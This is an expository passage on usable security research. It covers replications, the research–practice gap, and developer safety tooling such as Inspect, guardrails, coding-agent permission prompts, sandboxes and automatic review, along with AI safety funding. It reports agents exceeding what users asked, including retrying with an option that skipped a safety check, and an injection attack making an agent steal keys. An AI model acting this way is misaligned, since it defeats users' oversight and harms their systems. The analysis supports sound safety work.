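Fourteen of the 24 appeared at venues that had invited them, so the invitations seem at first to have worked. SOUPS also published replications more often than before. Of its 235 papers from 2016 to 2023, ten (4%) are on the list. For the years before 2016, the nearest figure comes from a similar study by Schmüser and colleagues (2026), which Mack and colleagues discuss. That study apparently found two replications among 167 SOUPS papers (1%).

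With so few papers, chance could account for the rise. The two searches also used different terms. Schmüser's team looked for the word "replication", which SOUPS authors had less reason to use before the symposium asked for replications, so the team may have missed some earlier ones. The invitation's wording has been stable since 2019, yet the list has no SOUPS replications from 2023 or 2024. CHI published six replications without inviting any, though it is a much larger conference, so its rate may be lower.

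Another possible explanation is one research group's interest in replications. Nine of the 24 papers had authors from the University of Bonn, and Matthew Smith co-authored eight of those. Judging by their authors, three of the nine appeared at SOUPS, three at CHI and three at USEC or EuroUSEC. The group evidently wanted to do replications whether or not a venue invited them. If Smith had worked on something else, the field might have had a third fewer replications.

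Mack and colleagues also asked the researchers behind the 24 papers why they had done replications, and 25 people replied. The most common reasons were to confirm or generalise a result, to see whether it had changed with time, and to save effort by reusing existing materials. The answers fell into eight themes, and none was an invitation from a conference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the calls prompted the work, because people may not think of a call for papers as a reason. Someone who has done a replication for other reasons still has to publish it, and would sensibly choose a symposium that has promised to consider it. The calls probably affected where replications appeared more than how many people did them. Yearly counts of the replications that SOUPS received and rejected would help to settle this, but they do not seem to be public.

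None of the 24 was an exact replication, which Mack and colleagues defined as having the same method and the same setting, including the same kind of participants. Nineteen changed the setting, 19 changed the method, and 14 changed both. The definition was strict, and even a switch from a five-point to a seven-point scale counted as a change. SOUPS also tells authors not to reuse outdated methods merely because the original study did. Exactly repeating the 2009 experiment on certificate warnings would require Firefox 2 and participants who were used to it, and the result would be of little use to browser designers now.

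When researchers change the participants or questions in a replication, a different result is hard to interpret. Suppose a survey of American students finds that 60% reuse their passwords, and a later survey of German pensioners, with reworded questions, finds 30%. The first result might have been wrong, Germans or pensioners might behave differently, or the new questions might have meant something else to respondents. Schmüser and colleagues reported that many of the replications they found did not confirm the original results, but changes like these leave it unclear how many of the originals were mistaken.

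Varying one feature at a time is more informative, and a series of studies on password storage came close to doing this. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues first asked computer science students to write code for storing passwords. They then hired freelance programmers who did not know the job was part of a study, and later tested programmers employed by German companies. Another paper repeated the freelance study without the deception. The series bears on a common objection to developer-centred security, that students in a laboratory may tell us little about professionals.

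The true number of replications is probably higher than 24. Suray and colleagues found six replications of papers from SOUPS 2019 alone, whereas the list by Mack and colleagues has only three that appeared by 2023. Suray's team considered theses and papers from any venue, and may have used a looser definition of replication. Even if the total were twice as large, replications would still be a small share of the hundreds of papers the field has published.

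### Between the paper and the product

All these counts cover only published research. The research–practice gap is the failure of research findings to reach practitioners, or of practitioners' problems to reach researchers. In a SOUPS 2024 paper, Julie Haney and her colleagues at NIST described it as a persistent problem in human-centred security. Even researchers with practical advice often struggled to make it visible, relevant and timely enough for security practitioners to use.

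Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers for *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* and found similar difficulties. The interviewees study the dangers that technology poses to particular groups, such as activists, refugees or victims of abusive partners, and how people in these groups try to protect themselves. Eighteen of the 23 worked at academic institutions.

Some of the obstacles they described come from how universities work. A doctoral student typically does the study, publishes it and graduates, leaving nobody to pursue the recommendations. Talking to journalists or officials takes time and rarely helps an academic career. Other obstacles concern the advice itself. A finding about one community may not apply to another, and researchers tend to repeat general recommendations, such as more transparency, without considering what they would cost the company that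 has to follow them. One interviewee learned of the academic research only after leaving a job in industry.

The interviewees wanted to reach designers and product teams, many of whom do not think of themselves as security practitioners. They suggested approaching companies through existing contacts and offering slides, one-page summaries or interface sketches along with the paper. Microsoft's experience with NEAT supports keeping such materials short.

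Researchers often cannot tell whether their advice had any effect. One interviewee had recommended in a paper that a service match people by gender, and the next year a major platform introduced a similar feature. "I can't say whether it was because of our work or not," the researcher said. The only evidence of influence is that the feature came after the paper, and only someone at the platform could provide better evidence. Usman and colleagues point out that the field has no standard way to report what happened after a study, such as whether anyone adopted its recommendations or how long a new service lasted.

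A few projects serve people directly, so the researchers do not have to wait for a company to act. Cornell Tech's Clinic to End Tech Abuse helps people whose partners use technology against them, and New York University's IoT Inspector lets people see what the connected devices in their homes are doing. But somebody has to maintain the software or staff the clinic for years, and research grants usually end much sooner.

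Researchers who invent new devices or ways to log in face further difficulties. *Prototyping Usable Privacy and Security Systems* reports interviews with 12 people who had built and tested such systems, half of them working only in academia and the rest partly or wholly in industry. Several could not afford suitable equipment. Many participants in one team's study complained about the device's weight, which made it harder to judge the idea itself. The team had only one device, so they could lend it to just one person at a time, and they never tested whether people could remember their passwords over a longer period.

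Companies were reluctant to help. One interviewee who wanted to try a design on real machines reported being told "you can't touch our machines". Another was allowed to observe security practices inside companies but not to publish the results. Firms may fear that a study will reveal a weakness. Without access, researchers test a cash machine or a door lock in a laboratory, and a company can reasonably object that the test was unrealistic.

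Academic incentives add to this. Some interviewees complained that reviewers demand thorough evaluations and give little credit for making something that works. Others blamed the researchers, including one who had reviewed papers by researchers who saw no reason to leave the laboratory as long as they could publish without leaving it. If a modest laboratory study is enough for a paper, while a working system takes years and may not get published, most people will choose the study.

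Not every abandoned prototype is a failure to bridge the gap. One interviewee observed that many proposed ways of logging in had not worked out. It is normal to use a prototype to test an idea with few resources and then drop it, and a field that turned every prototype into a product would be testing too few ideas.

There are also claims of success. *Prototyping Usable Privacy and Security Systems* credits PassPoints, the picture password presented at the first SOUPS, and two other designs with inspiring the patterns that people draw to unlock Android phones. But as support it cites only the papers that introduced the three designs. Those papers show that the idea of a graphical password existed before Android, but it would take a statement from one of Android's designers to show that they got the idea from these designs.

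In both studies, nearly everyone interviewed was a researcher, so the interviews are good evidence of what discourages researchers from pursuing adoption but poorer evidence of why companies turn recommendations down. Academic designers might not have guessed, for example, how much toolbar space mattered to Chrome's team. Neither study compared projects that reached the public with similar ones that did not, so it is hard to say which obstacles matter most.

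The workshop scheduled for 23 August 2026 was a response to these complaints. Its organisers wrote in SOUPS (2026) that projects too often end with a published paper and no further effort to change anything, and that the community has no established methods for reporting the later effects of research. The second point also appears in the 2025 interview study, and the three people who wrote that study were among the workshop's ten organisers.

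Each participant was to submit an essay of about 500 words on their work, any effect it had had outside research, and the difficulties they had met or expected. The afternoon programme had a panel on routes to impact, then group discussions of technology design, policy and community programmes, then 35 minutes to draw conclusions and plan next steps. The organisers invited researchers at every career stage, including those in industry and government, but did not specifically invite the designers and product managers whom the interviewees had found hard to reach.

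## Developer tools and usability work at AI companies and institutes, 2023–2026

The product teams that usable-security researchers want to reach now include those at AI companies, and many of these companies' customers are programmers. These programmers do three kinds of work, and one person may do all three in a week. Some build products on a model, such as a chatbot for a pharmacy, and install filters for harmful questions and answers. Some test what a model can do or will do. Others supervise coding agents and may have to decide dozens of times a day whether to let an agent run a command on their computer.

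The software for these jobs is safety tooling. As with the encryption libraries of the 2010s, a developer can get it running and still have little protection. Several user studies of permission prompts appeared in 2026 alone, but studies of people who install filters or write tests are hard to find.

### Testing a model with Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect in May 2024. Inspect is a free Python framework for writing and running tests of language models. In the documentation, the UK AI Security Institute calls each test a task and divides it into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. One of its examples tests whether a model can keep track of who knows what:

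```python
Task(
    dataset=example_dataset("theory_of_mind"),
    solver=[chain_of_thought(), generate(), self_critique()],
    scorer=model_graded_fact(),
)
```

The dataset pairs each question with a target answer. In one sample question from the UK AI Security Institute, Hannah and Noah enter a patio where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model must say where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry". For Noah, the answer would be the bucket, because he left before she moved the sweater.

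The solver gets an answer from the model. This one prompts the model to reason step by step, sends the question, and then has the model critique and revise its answer. A simpler solver would only send the question, and a more complex one could run an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer compares the answer with the target. Here a model grades the answer, because an exact text match would reject a correct answer such as "She'll go to the pantry, since she put it there".

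This design is convenient for developers. An evaluator can replace the questions without changing the solver, or try the same questions with a different solver, and she doesn't have to write code to contact the model or record its answers. But she still has to make sure her questions measure what she cares about. To find out whether a model would help with fraud, she would need realistic requests and a scorer that distinguishes a refusal from a vague but useful answer. The scorer line above doesn't name a grading model, so anyone who copies it gets Inspect's default. She should grade some answers herself to see whether she agrees with the grading model. A bad scorer is easy to miss because the test still runs and produces a number, just as insecure code seemed to work for participants in the Python experiment.

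Evaluators who give a model tools also have to limit what the model can reach. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reference* for Inspect lists a module for this, "Approvers and approval policies". Anthropic and Meta attributed some 2026 testing incidents to misconfiguration, but this does not show that better tools would have prevented them.

There is some evidence that people use Inspect. It has more than 200 ready-made tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute, so many evaluators can start by running someone else's test. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains the collection. Contributors have included the AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. The maintainers now accept code only from people they have approved in advance. Anyone else can list a test they host themselves, or report a fault and upload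 logs that demonstrate it.

An older snapshot of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* on GitHub showed 1,281 stars and 286 copies made by other programmers. The contributions from other organisations are better evidence of use than stars, which are little more than bookmarks, but neither measures how many evaluators get a trustworthy result. The institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released that May, was still labelled a beta.

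Some of Inspect's documentation is now written for coding agents rather than people. The institute publishes an index for them, and a plugin gives them instructions for monitoring a running test and reading its logs. An evaluator who uses a coding agent may never open the manual, so a usability study of Inspect would have to include the agent's mistakes as well as the evaluator's.

### Filters for products built on a model

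Developers who build on a model often put a filter, or guardrail, between the model and their customers. Guardrails AI, for example, is an open-source library of checks, such as one for personal data. The developer chooses which checks to run and what the product should do when one fails. The product might block the answer, try to correct it, or only record the failure. If it only records the failure, the customer still sees the answer.

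In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared Guardrails AI with filters from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and their own employer, Enkrypt AI. They found that stronger protection often made the filtered product less useful. Because of that affiliation, their comparison needs independent confirmation, but any filter that makes mistakes involves this trade-off.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, 100 of which are attempts to get harmful advice. A filter catches 90 of these but also blocks 1% of the other 99,900 messages. That is 999 harmless messages, or about 11 of every 12 it blocks. One might come from a parent asking how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a child. A stricter setting would catch more of the remaining ten attempts but also block more parents' questions. A developer can't choose the setting from a published comparison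 and has to test the filter on messages like those her own customers send.

A vendor's comparison also cannot show how many other developers set up these products or how well they do it. An arXiv search for interviews with people who implement guardrails returned no user study, though one search could have missed some. Researchers could fill this gap with a version of the Python encryption experiment, assigning developers to different guardrail libraries and giving them the same task.

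### From permission prompts to automatic review

Coding agents have made permission prompts part of many programmers' working day. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file or running almost any command. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

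A high approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless, as it was for Windows Vista, because most of an agent's commands are harmless. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole pieces of work, which is better evidence of whether they pay attention. They may have rejected a plan because they disliked the approach rather than because it was dangerous, but they must at least have considered it.

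Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts with "python". An agent can write a Python program to do almost anything, so such a rule gives it nearly unlimited permission.

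OpenAI found the same rule among a sizeable minority of people using its Codex agent inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that too many approval requests had made users less secure. Adams and Sasse had described similar behaviour among employees who got round burdensome password rules.

One remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what it can access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to limit both files and network connections. If an agent can read any file and send data anywhere, a malicious instruction on a web page could make it steal the user's login keys. If only its network access is limited, it may be able to alter system files and escape the sandbox. With both limits in place, Claude Code could run commands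 without asking the user for permission.

Three companies have published figures on how much this helps:

| Product | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2025 | 84% fewer permission prompts in Anthropic's internal use |
| Codex, April 2026 | 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox in OpenAI's internal use |
| Cursor, a code editor with an agent | Agents in a sandbox stopped 40% less often |

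Anthropic and Cursor compared agents with and without a sandbox, whereas OpenAI reported only how often its agent stayed inside one. Staff at an AI company may also have unusually well-configured computers. Still, all three results suggest that many approval prompts were about routine work and that better boundaries can remove them. Chrome's team had dealt with many false certificate warnings in the same way.

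A sandbox is more useful when it is on by default than when developers have to turn it on. Codex runs in a sandbox by default, with network access turned off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and the code editor Zed sandboxes its agent's terminal by default. Developers still have to adjust the sandbox's boundary to their projects. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who get too many approval requests for routine actions to adjust the boundary before changing the rules for approving exceptions. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read.

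Some useful actions have to cross the boundary, and both companies now use a second model to review them. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user without this review. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent continued in a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped for user input after the other three.

Anthropic released its version, auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The agent can read files and edit those in the project without review. For most other actions, a model first gives a quick yes or no, erring on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the action at length before deciding. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect the decision. After three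 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

Auto mode's defaults are cautious. It ships with more than 20 rules against actions such as mass deletion and sending internal data outside, and it initially trusts only the project's own repository. A developer who wants it to trust her company's servers has to add them.

Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's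 history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

The company then tested how carefully people review them. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the company was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring their approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

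This is strong evidence that many people approve prompts without reading them, but people may refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in ordinary work. The testers were not using their own code, so they had nothing to lose. The phishing experiments had the same problem. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because it was about to change its product. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but the people who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

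Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions. In an outside test with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material, none of 720 attacks succeeded with auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models themselves account for most of that result.

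On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. People who keep the default no longer have to approve each command, but they may not know what a second model has approved. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the agents tended either to ask for permission constantly or to leave decisions to a model with little explanation. When they chose "Needs approval" for an email account connected to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, it still created a draft without asking. They could not turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool. In Codex, by contrast, automatic review was a visible setting that users could turn off.

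### How far browser warnings are a guide

People get used to prompts from agents much as they got used to browser warnings, but several solutions that worked for browsers are hard to apply to agents.

Chrome's team could write one warning for one kind of error and test it on thousands of people before release. An agent generates its commands as it works, so nobody can test every permission request in advance. Designers can test the text that accompanies a command, such as a line saying whether the user can undo it, but they must rely on software to fill in that line correctly.

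A browser can also recommend the same safe choice to everyone, which is to leave the site. Leaving does little harm if the warning was a false alarm, unless someone really needs the page. But refusing a step that an agent needs to take prevents it from finishing the user's task. Whether to approve the step depends on what the user meant. If she asked an agent to clear out old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, she may have meant only the copies on her laptop. Another user might have wanted the command that deletes everyone's copies. Only the user knows which she meant, and Microsoft's NEAT guidance called this kind of information "unique knowledge".

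When a user heeds a certificate warning and leaves a website, the browser doesn't look for another way to load it, but an agent may try another method after a refusal. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent failed a safety check while deploying software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. A refusal therefore needs to make clear whether the user objects to the specific command or to the whole approach.

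Finally, the consequences may fall on other people. A developer who approves the wrong command could delete her employer's database. In this respect, agent prompts are more like the certificate checks that app developers turned off than like browser warnings.

### Studies of people who supervise agents

Anthropic's experiment measured whether people stopped a dangerous command but not what they were thinking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked software practitioners about this in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

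| Answer | Share of those 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra rights more carefully | 76.6% |
| Are more likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never give an agent full control of the system | 56.1% |

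The answers suggest that people save their attention for requests that look risky, which is sensible when there are too many to read. One interviewee complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But some risky requests look safe. Almost everyone was more comfortable with read-only access, yet an agent that reads a file of passwords and can reach the internet could send the passwords to someone else.

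Far more people reported reading requests carefully (47.7%) than caught Anthropic's dangerous command (13.6%). The gap may reflect differences between the two samples and situations, and some people may have read the command without recognising the danger. People may also overstate how carefully they read, as Android users did. Salerno and colleagues did not observe anyone answering a prompt, so their study is better evidence about people's reasons than about how often they pay attention.

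*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) examined whether developers who are careful about an agent's code are also careful about its actions. The researchers surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

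Reviewing code cannot make up for carelessly approving an agent's actions. If an agent reads a password file and sends the contents to a website, the finished code may not show it. Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a record of what their agents had done.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many prompts they approve. The result suggests that warning developers about the dangers will not be enough, though hearing about a problem is unlikely to make people careless. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure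 could cause serious harm also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action than the other respondents did.

Developers who inspected "diffs", which show which lines of code have changed, were less likely to approve four of the most sensitive kinds of action without close review. They may just be more careful people. Still, this finding and the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans are good reasons to test whether people judge requests better when they can see the likely effect instead of just the command.

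The survey relied on developers' own accounts, and the sample was not representative. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded almost two-thirds, mostly because respondents had finished implausibly quickly. They also screened for AI-written answers.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether setting rules in advance works better than answering a prompt for each action. The 113 participants had no professional software background, so the results may not apply to developers. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day's worth of tasks, such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, another left the decisions to a model, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of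 four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the time saved was small enough to be due to chance once Yan included the time spent setting rules. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they approved 133 when asked, and their "allow" rules let through the other 15.

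People may have trusted a request more because it had already passed through their own rules, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Participants who had to review every action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. They saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of these should have been refused, so they had less opportunity to form a habit of approving.

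Software could instead predict what a user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a survey of 205 users about hypothetical requests for their data and describes a preliminary system that predicts their answers. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a tired user may approve things she would normally refuse. A system that learned from those approvals would keep approving the same things on her behalf.

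### Who works on usability

The published work on agent permissions comes largely from engineers and alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI published its account of automatic review on its alignment blog and noted that a team called Alignment Oversight was hiring. The Anthropic engineer who described how auto mode works thanked about a dozen colleagues. Neither account mentions a team responsible for making safety features usable, as Enamel was at Chrome. This is weak evidence that no such team exists, because companies don't have to list their designers in technical articles. Job descriptions and staff pages would be better evidence.

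The companies do measure some aspects of usability. Trębacz and colleagues' main usability measure was the reviewing model's approval rate, which was 99.1% for actions that crossed the sandbox boundary. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so the figure is meaningful only alongside their safety tests, in which the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of an agent going too far. They also monitor delays, frequently flagged commands, and how often users override the reviewer's decisions. Telemetry like this can identify an annoying rule but not whether users understand what the reviewer protects them from.

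Michael and Roesner's research on agent permissions at the University of Washington cites a 2012 usable security paper, *How to Ask for Permission*, by Felt, Egelman and their colleagues. The National Science Foundation and Microsoft supported their work. Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems and found that 12 were designed to reduce the work of setting permissions, mostly by letting users write rules in ordinary language or by predicting what users would want. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later, while most of the commercial agents allowed this to some extent.

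Chrome's team compared different designs for its warnings, but the AI companies have published no such comparison for their prompts. Anthropic could have shown half of its 1,053 testers a redesigned prompt to help establish whether people missed the dangerous command because of how the prompt looked or because they had already seen so many prompts.

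## Conferences, funding and training in AI safety, 2022–2026

An academic who wanted to compare permission prompts would need a conference that would publish the results, money to pay participants, and students who understood both AI systems and experiments with people. Usable security got these from SOUPS, NSF and Carnegie Mellon, among others. AI safety has gained several conferences and funding programmes since 2022, and a hypothetical study helps show whether they would support research on developers. Suppose a team gives 60 developers an afternoon to protect a pharmacy's chatbot, each using one of three guardrail libraries. The team then tests each chatbot and counts the harmful requests it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks.

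### Where the study could appear

The fourth Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) took place in Munich in March 2026. IEEE's call for papers listed eight topics, starting with new attacks and new defences. The guardrail study would fit best under "secure and safe machine learning in practice", which would also cover a company's report on running a filter for millions of customers. The call did not mention studies of users or developers, but its list was not exhaustive, so the team could still submit its paper. The team would not know whether any referee had judged an experiment on programmers before.

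A smaller workshop, Safe AI, was more explicit. Its 2025 *Call for Papers* listed HCI for understanding or auditing AI, as well as software engineering approaches to design and testing. The guardrail study could fit under either topic. However, the final deadline was 13 June and decisions were promised by 18 June, which left referees very little time to check how a team recruited its participants and analysed their behaviour.

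The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI also accepts research on people. The proceedings it published in July 2026 include a study of how people's wish to have robots take over a task relates to the time they spend on it and their well-being. Another paper proposes using several AI agents to keep a language model from revealing private information in the wrong context. Developers might well want to install such a system, and a follow-up study could test whether they set it up correctly.

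Conferences on usable security have the opposite strength. Their referees, like those on CHI's privacy and security subcommittee, know how to judge experiments with people. The call for SOUPS 2026, as copied by the conference listing site MyHuiban, covered "all areas of usable privacy and security", including field studies and usability evaluations. The guardrail study would qualify if the filter protected customers' personal data or kept attackers out. It would be harder to place a study of evaluators who use Inspect to test whether a model can track who knows what, because the evaluators' mistakes do not directly threaten anyone's security or privacy.

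SOUPS workshops have begun to cover AI agents. HATS's *Who Gets to Decide?* was held on 23 August 2026. Its organisers were concerned that people might lose oversight as AI systems begin to act without waiting for approval. One of their examples was a software engineer evaluating AI-written code.

The organisers of USEC, another usable security meeting, used NDSS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 to encourage AI researchers to submit work. They also announced a Test of Time Award for research with a lasting impact. One paper listed in NDSS's *Symposium on Usable Security and Privacy (USEC) 2026 Accepted Papers* surveys Americans' views on privacy in AI chatbots. In another, Lorrie Cranor, Norman Sadeh and six colleagues evaluated UsersFirst, a method for anticipating problems with a product's privacy notices and choices. This paper is closer in form to a study of safety tooling because it tests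 a method for people who build or review products, though in privacy rather than AI safety.

Software engineering conferences may suit the guardrail study best. CAIN, a conference on AI engineering, covers the software built around a model, which includes guardrails. CAIN's *Call for Papers* for 2027 lists security and safety among three subjects of particular interest. CAIN rejects papers that are entirely about models before peer review. It also prefers work on agents "beyond coding agents", so a study of the prompts in Claude Code would be a lower priority.

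The *Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems* (RAISE, 2026) at ESORICS, a European security conference, invited evidence from people who run such systems, including experience reports, negative results and findings about the gap between academic assumptions and daily operations. A finding that all three guardrail libraries did equally badly, for example, would be useful to developers, but a conference looking for new defences might not publish it.

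### What the funders ask for

AI safety researchers can apply for much larger grants than usable security researchers could in the early 2000s. Some of the main programmes come closer than others to addressing whether developers can use the results.

| Programme | Total | Each grant | Dates | Closest wording to developers' use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Up to $1.5 million | Deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 | Design principles "which practitioners can leverage" |
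| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety | About $40 million | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | Closed April 2025 | Use of interpretability on "useful and realistic tasks" |
| UK Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | March to August 2025 | "AI tools, evaluations, and mitigations" |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | About £4 million | Up to £200,000 | Closed; 20 projects chosen | Methods for operating AI safely at scale |
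| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Launched July 2025; closed | "Actionability" as a criterion |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | No total in the call | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above | Deadline 17 May 2026 | How to communicate uncertainty about safety |

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) came closest. NSF said it would count the programme a success if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to deploy and back up the explanation with rigorous evidence. It also included reliability under human error in its notions of safety.

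But applicants did not have to study developers. They had to validate their methods through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual systems, which a team could do without anyone else trying the method. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability had left a similar gap. NSF also excluded research on defending these systems against adversaries, so the guardrail study would have had to focus on accidental harm.

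Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, contributed $5 million to the programme. NSF put the first awards at $10.9 million, and the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that they went to 11 projects. That is about $1 million per project, compared with about $135,000 in NSF's 2001 security programme. NSF has since archived the call for proposals, and it is unclear whether anything has replaced it.

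Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, and none was about whether developers could use safety methods. One was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The funder wanted to know whether interpretability methods could beat simpler ones at realistic tasks, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave. A method might do so when its inventors use it and still be too difficult for anyone else to use. Another area concerned AI systems that trick the people who rate their answers. A study of this would involve people as raters, rather than as developers who have to install and configure something.

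Open Philanthropy said its list was biased toward areas its grant evaluators knew. It was willing to fund other work but gave priority to the listed areas. A funder without HCI specialists would therefore be less likely to list usability, and less likely to receive the proposals that might persuade it to hire some. When usability is listed, applicants at least know that someone will read their proposal with interest, though the NSF awards of 2004 show that a listing does not guarantee much money.

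The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is unusual in both funding research and making a tool that developers use, Inspect. It could pay for a usability study of Inspect and then act on the results. UK AISI's *Grants* says that researchers supported by its Challenge Fund would work with the institute's experts, and that their results might be used to test real models. Applicants had to show "clear pathways to impact". These terms would have suited a study of Inspect, although the fund's stated priorities included cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI rather than usability. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's notice board for contracts and grants, gave the fund's closing date as 1 August 2025.

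The institute's other early programme funded research on what happens when hospitals, banks and energy networks depend on AI. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, contrasts this with most AI safety funding, which goes to research on individual models. A study of how a hospital's developers work might have qualified, because they are part of the wider system in which AI is used.

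The largest British programme is the Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so fewer than one in 13 succeeded. No browser maker helped fund NSF's early usable security programmes. Company money could help researchers reach product teams, which usable security researchers have found hard to do, but it could also make them reluctant to publish a harsh assessment of a sponsor's product.

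UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions for the project: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Both concern the AI's behaviour, so neither covers a developer who installs a working safeguard incorrectly, although an applicant could argue that the first does because a safeguard has to work when ordinary developers use it.

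The institute judged every first-stage application partly on "actionability", and the successful projects include work in cognitive science as well as mathematics and economics. Some could lead to studies with people. For example, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is trying to make a model's reasoning easier for people to inspect, and an experiment could test whether people do find it easier. The institute had planned a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

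British announcements also mention "adoption", but they mean the adoption of AI, not developers' adoption of safety methods. The UK government said that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported the same hope for the Challenge Fund. Both meant that more people and businesses would use AI if they trusted it. A business could therefore adopt AI in this sense and still configure its guardrails incorrectly.

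Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, is the best prospect for a carefully argued proposal. It warned applicants in 2026 that it tends to reject proposals for tools or tests without a credible argument for their validity. One form of validity in its *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is predictive validity, meaning that test results predict what happens in real use. For example, a filter might block 95% of harmful requests when its makers install it for a published comparison, but 60% in products that other developers have set up. The comparison would then predict little about the filter's performance in those products, and the guardrail study could measure the difference.

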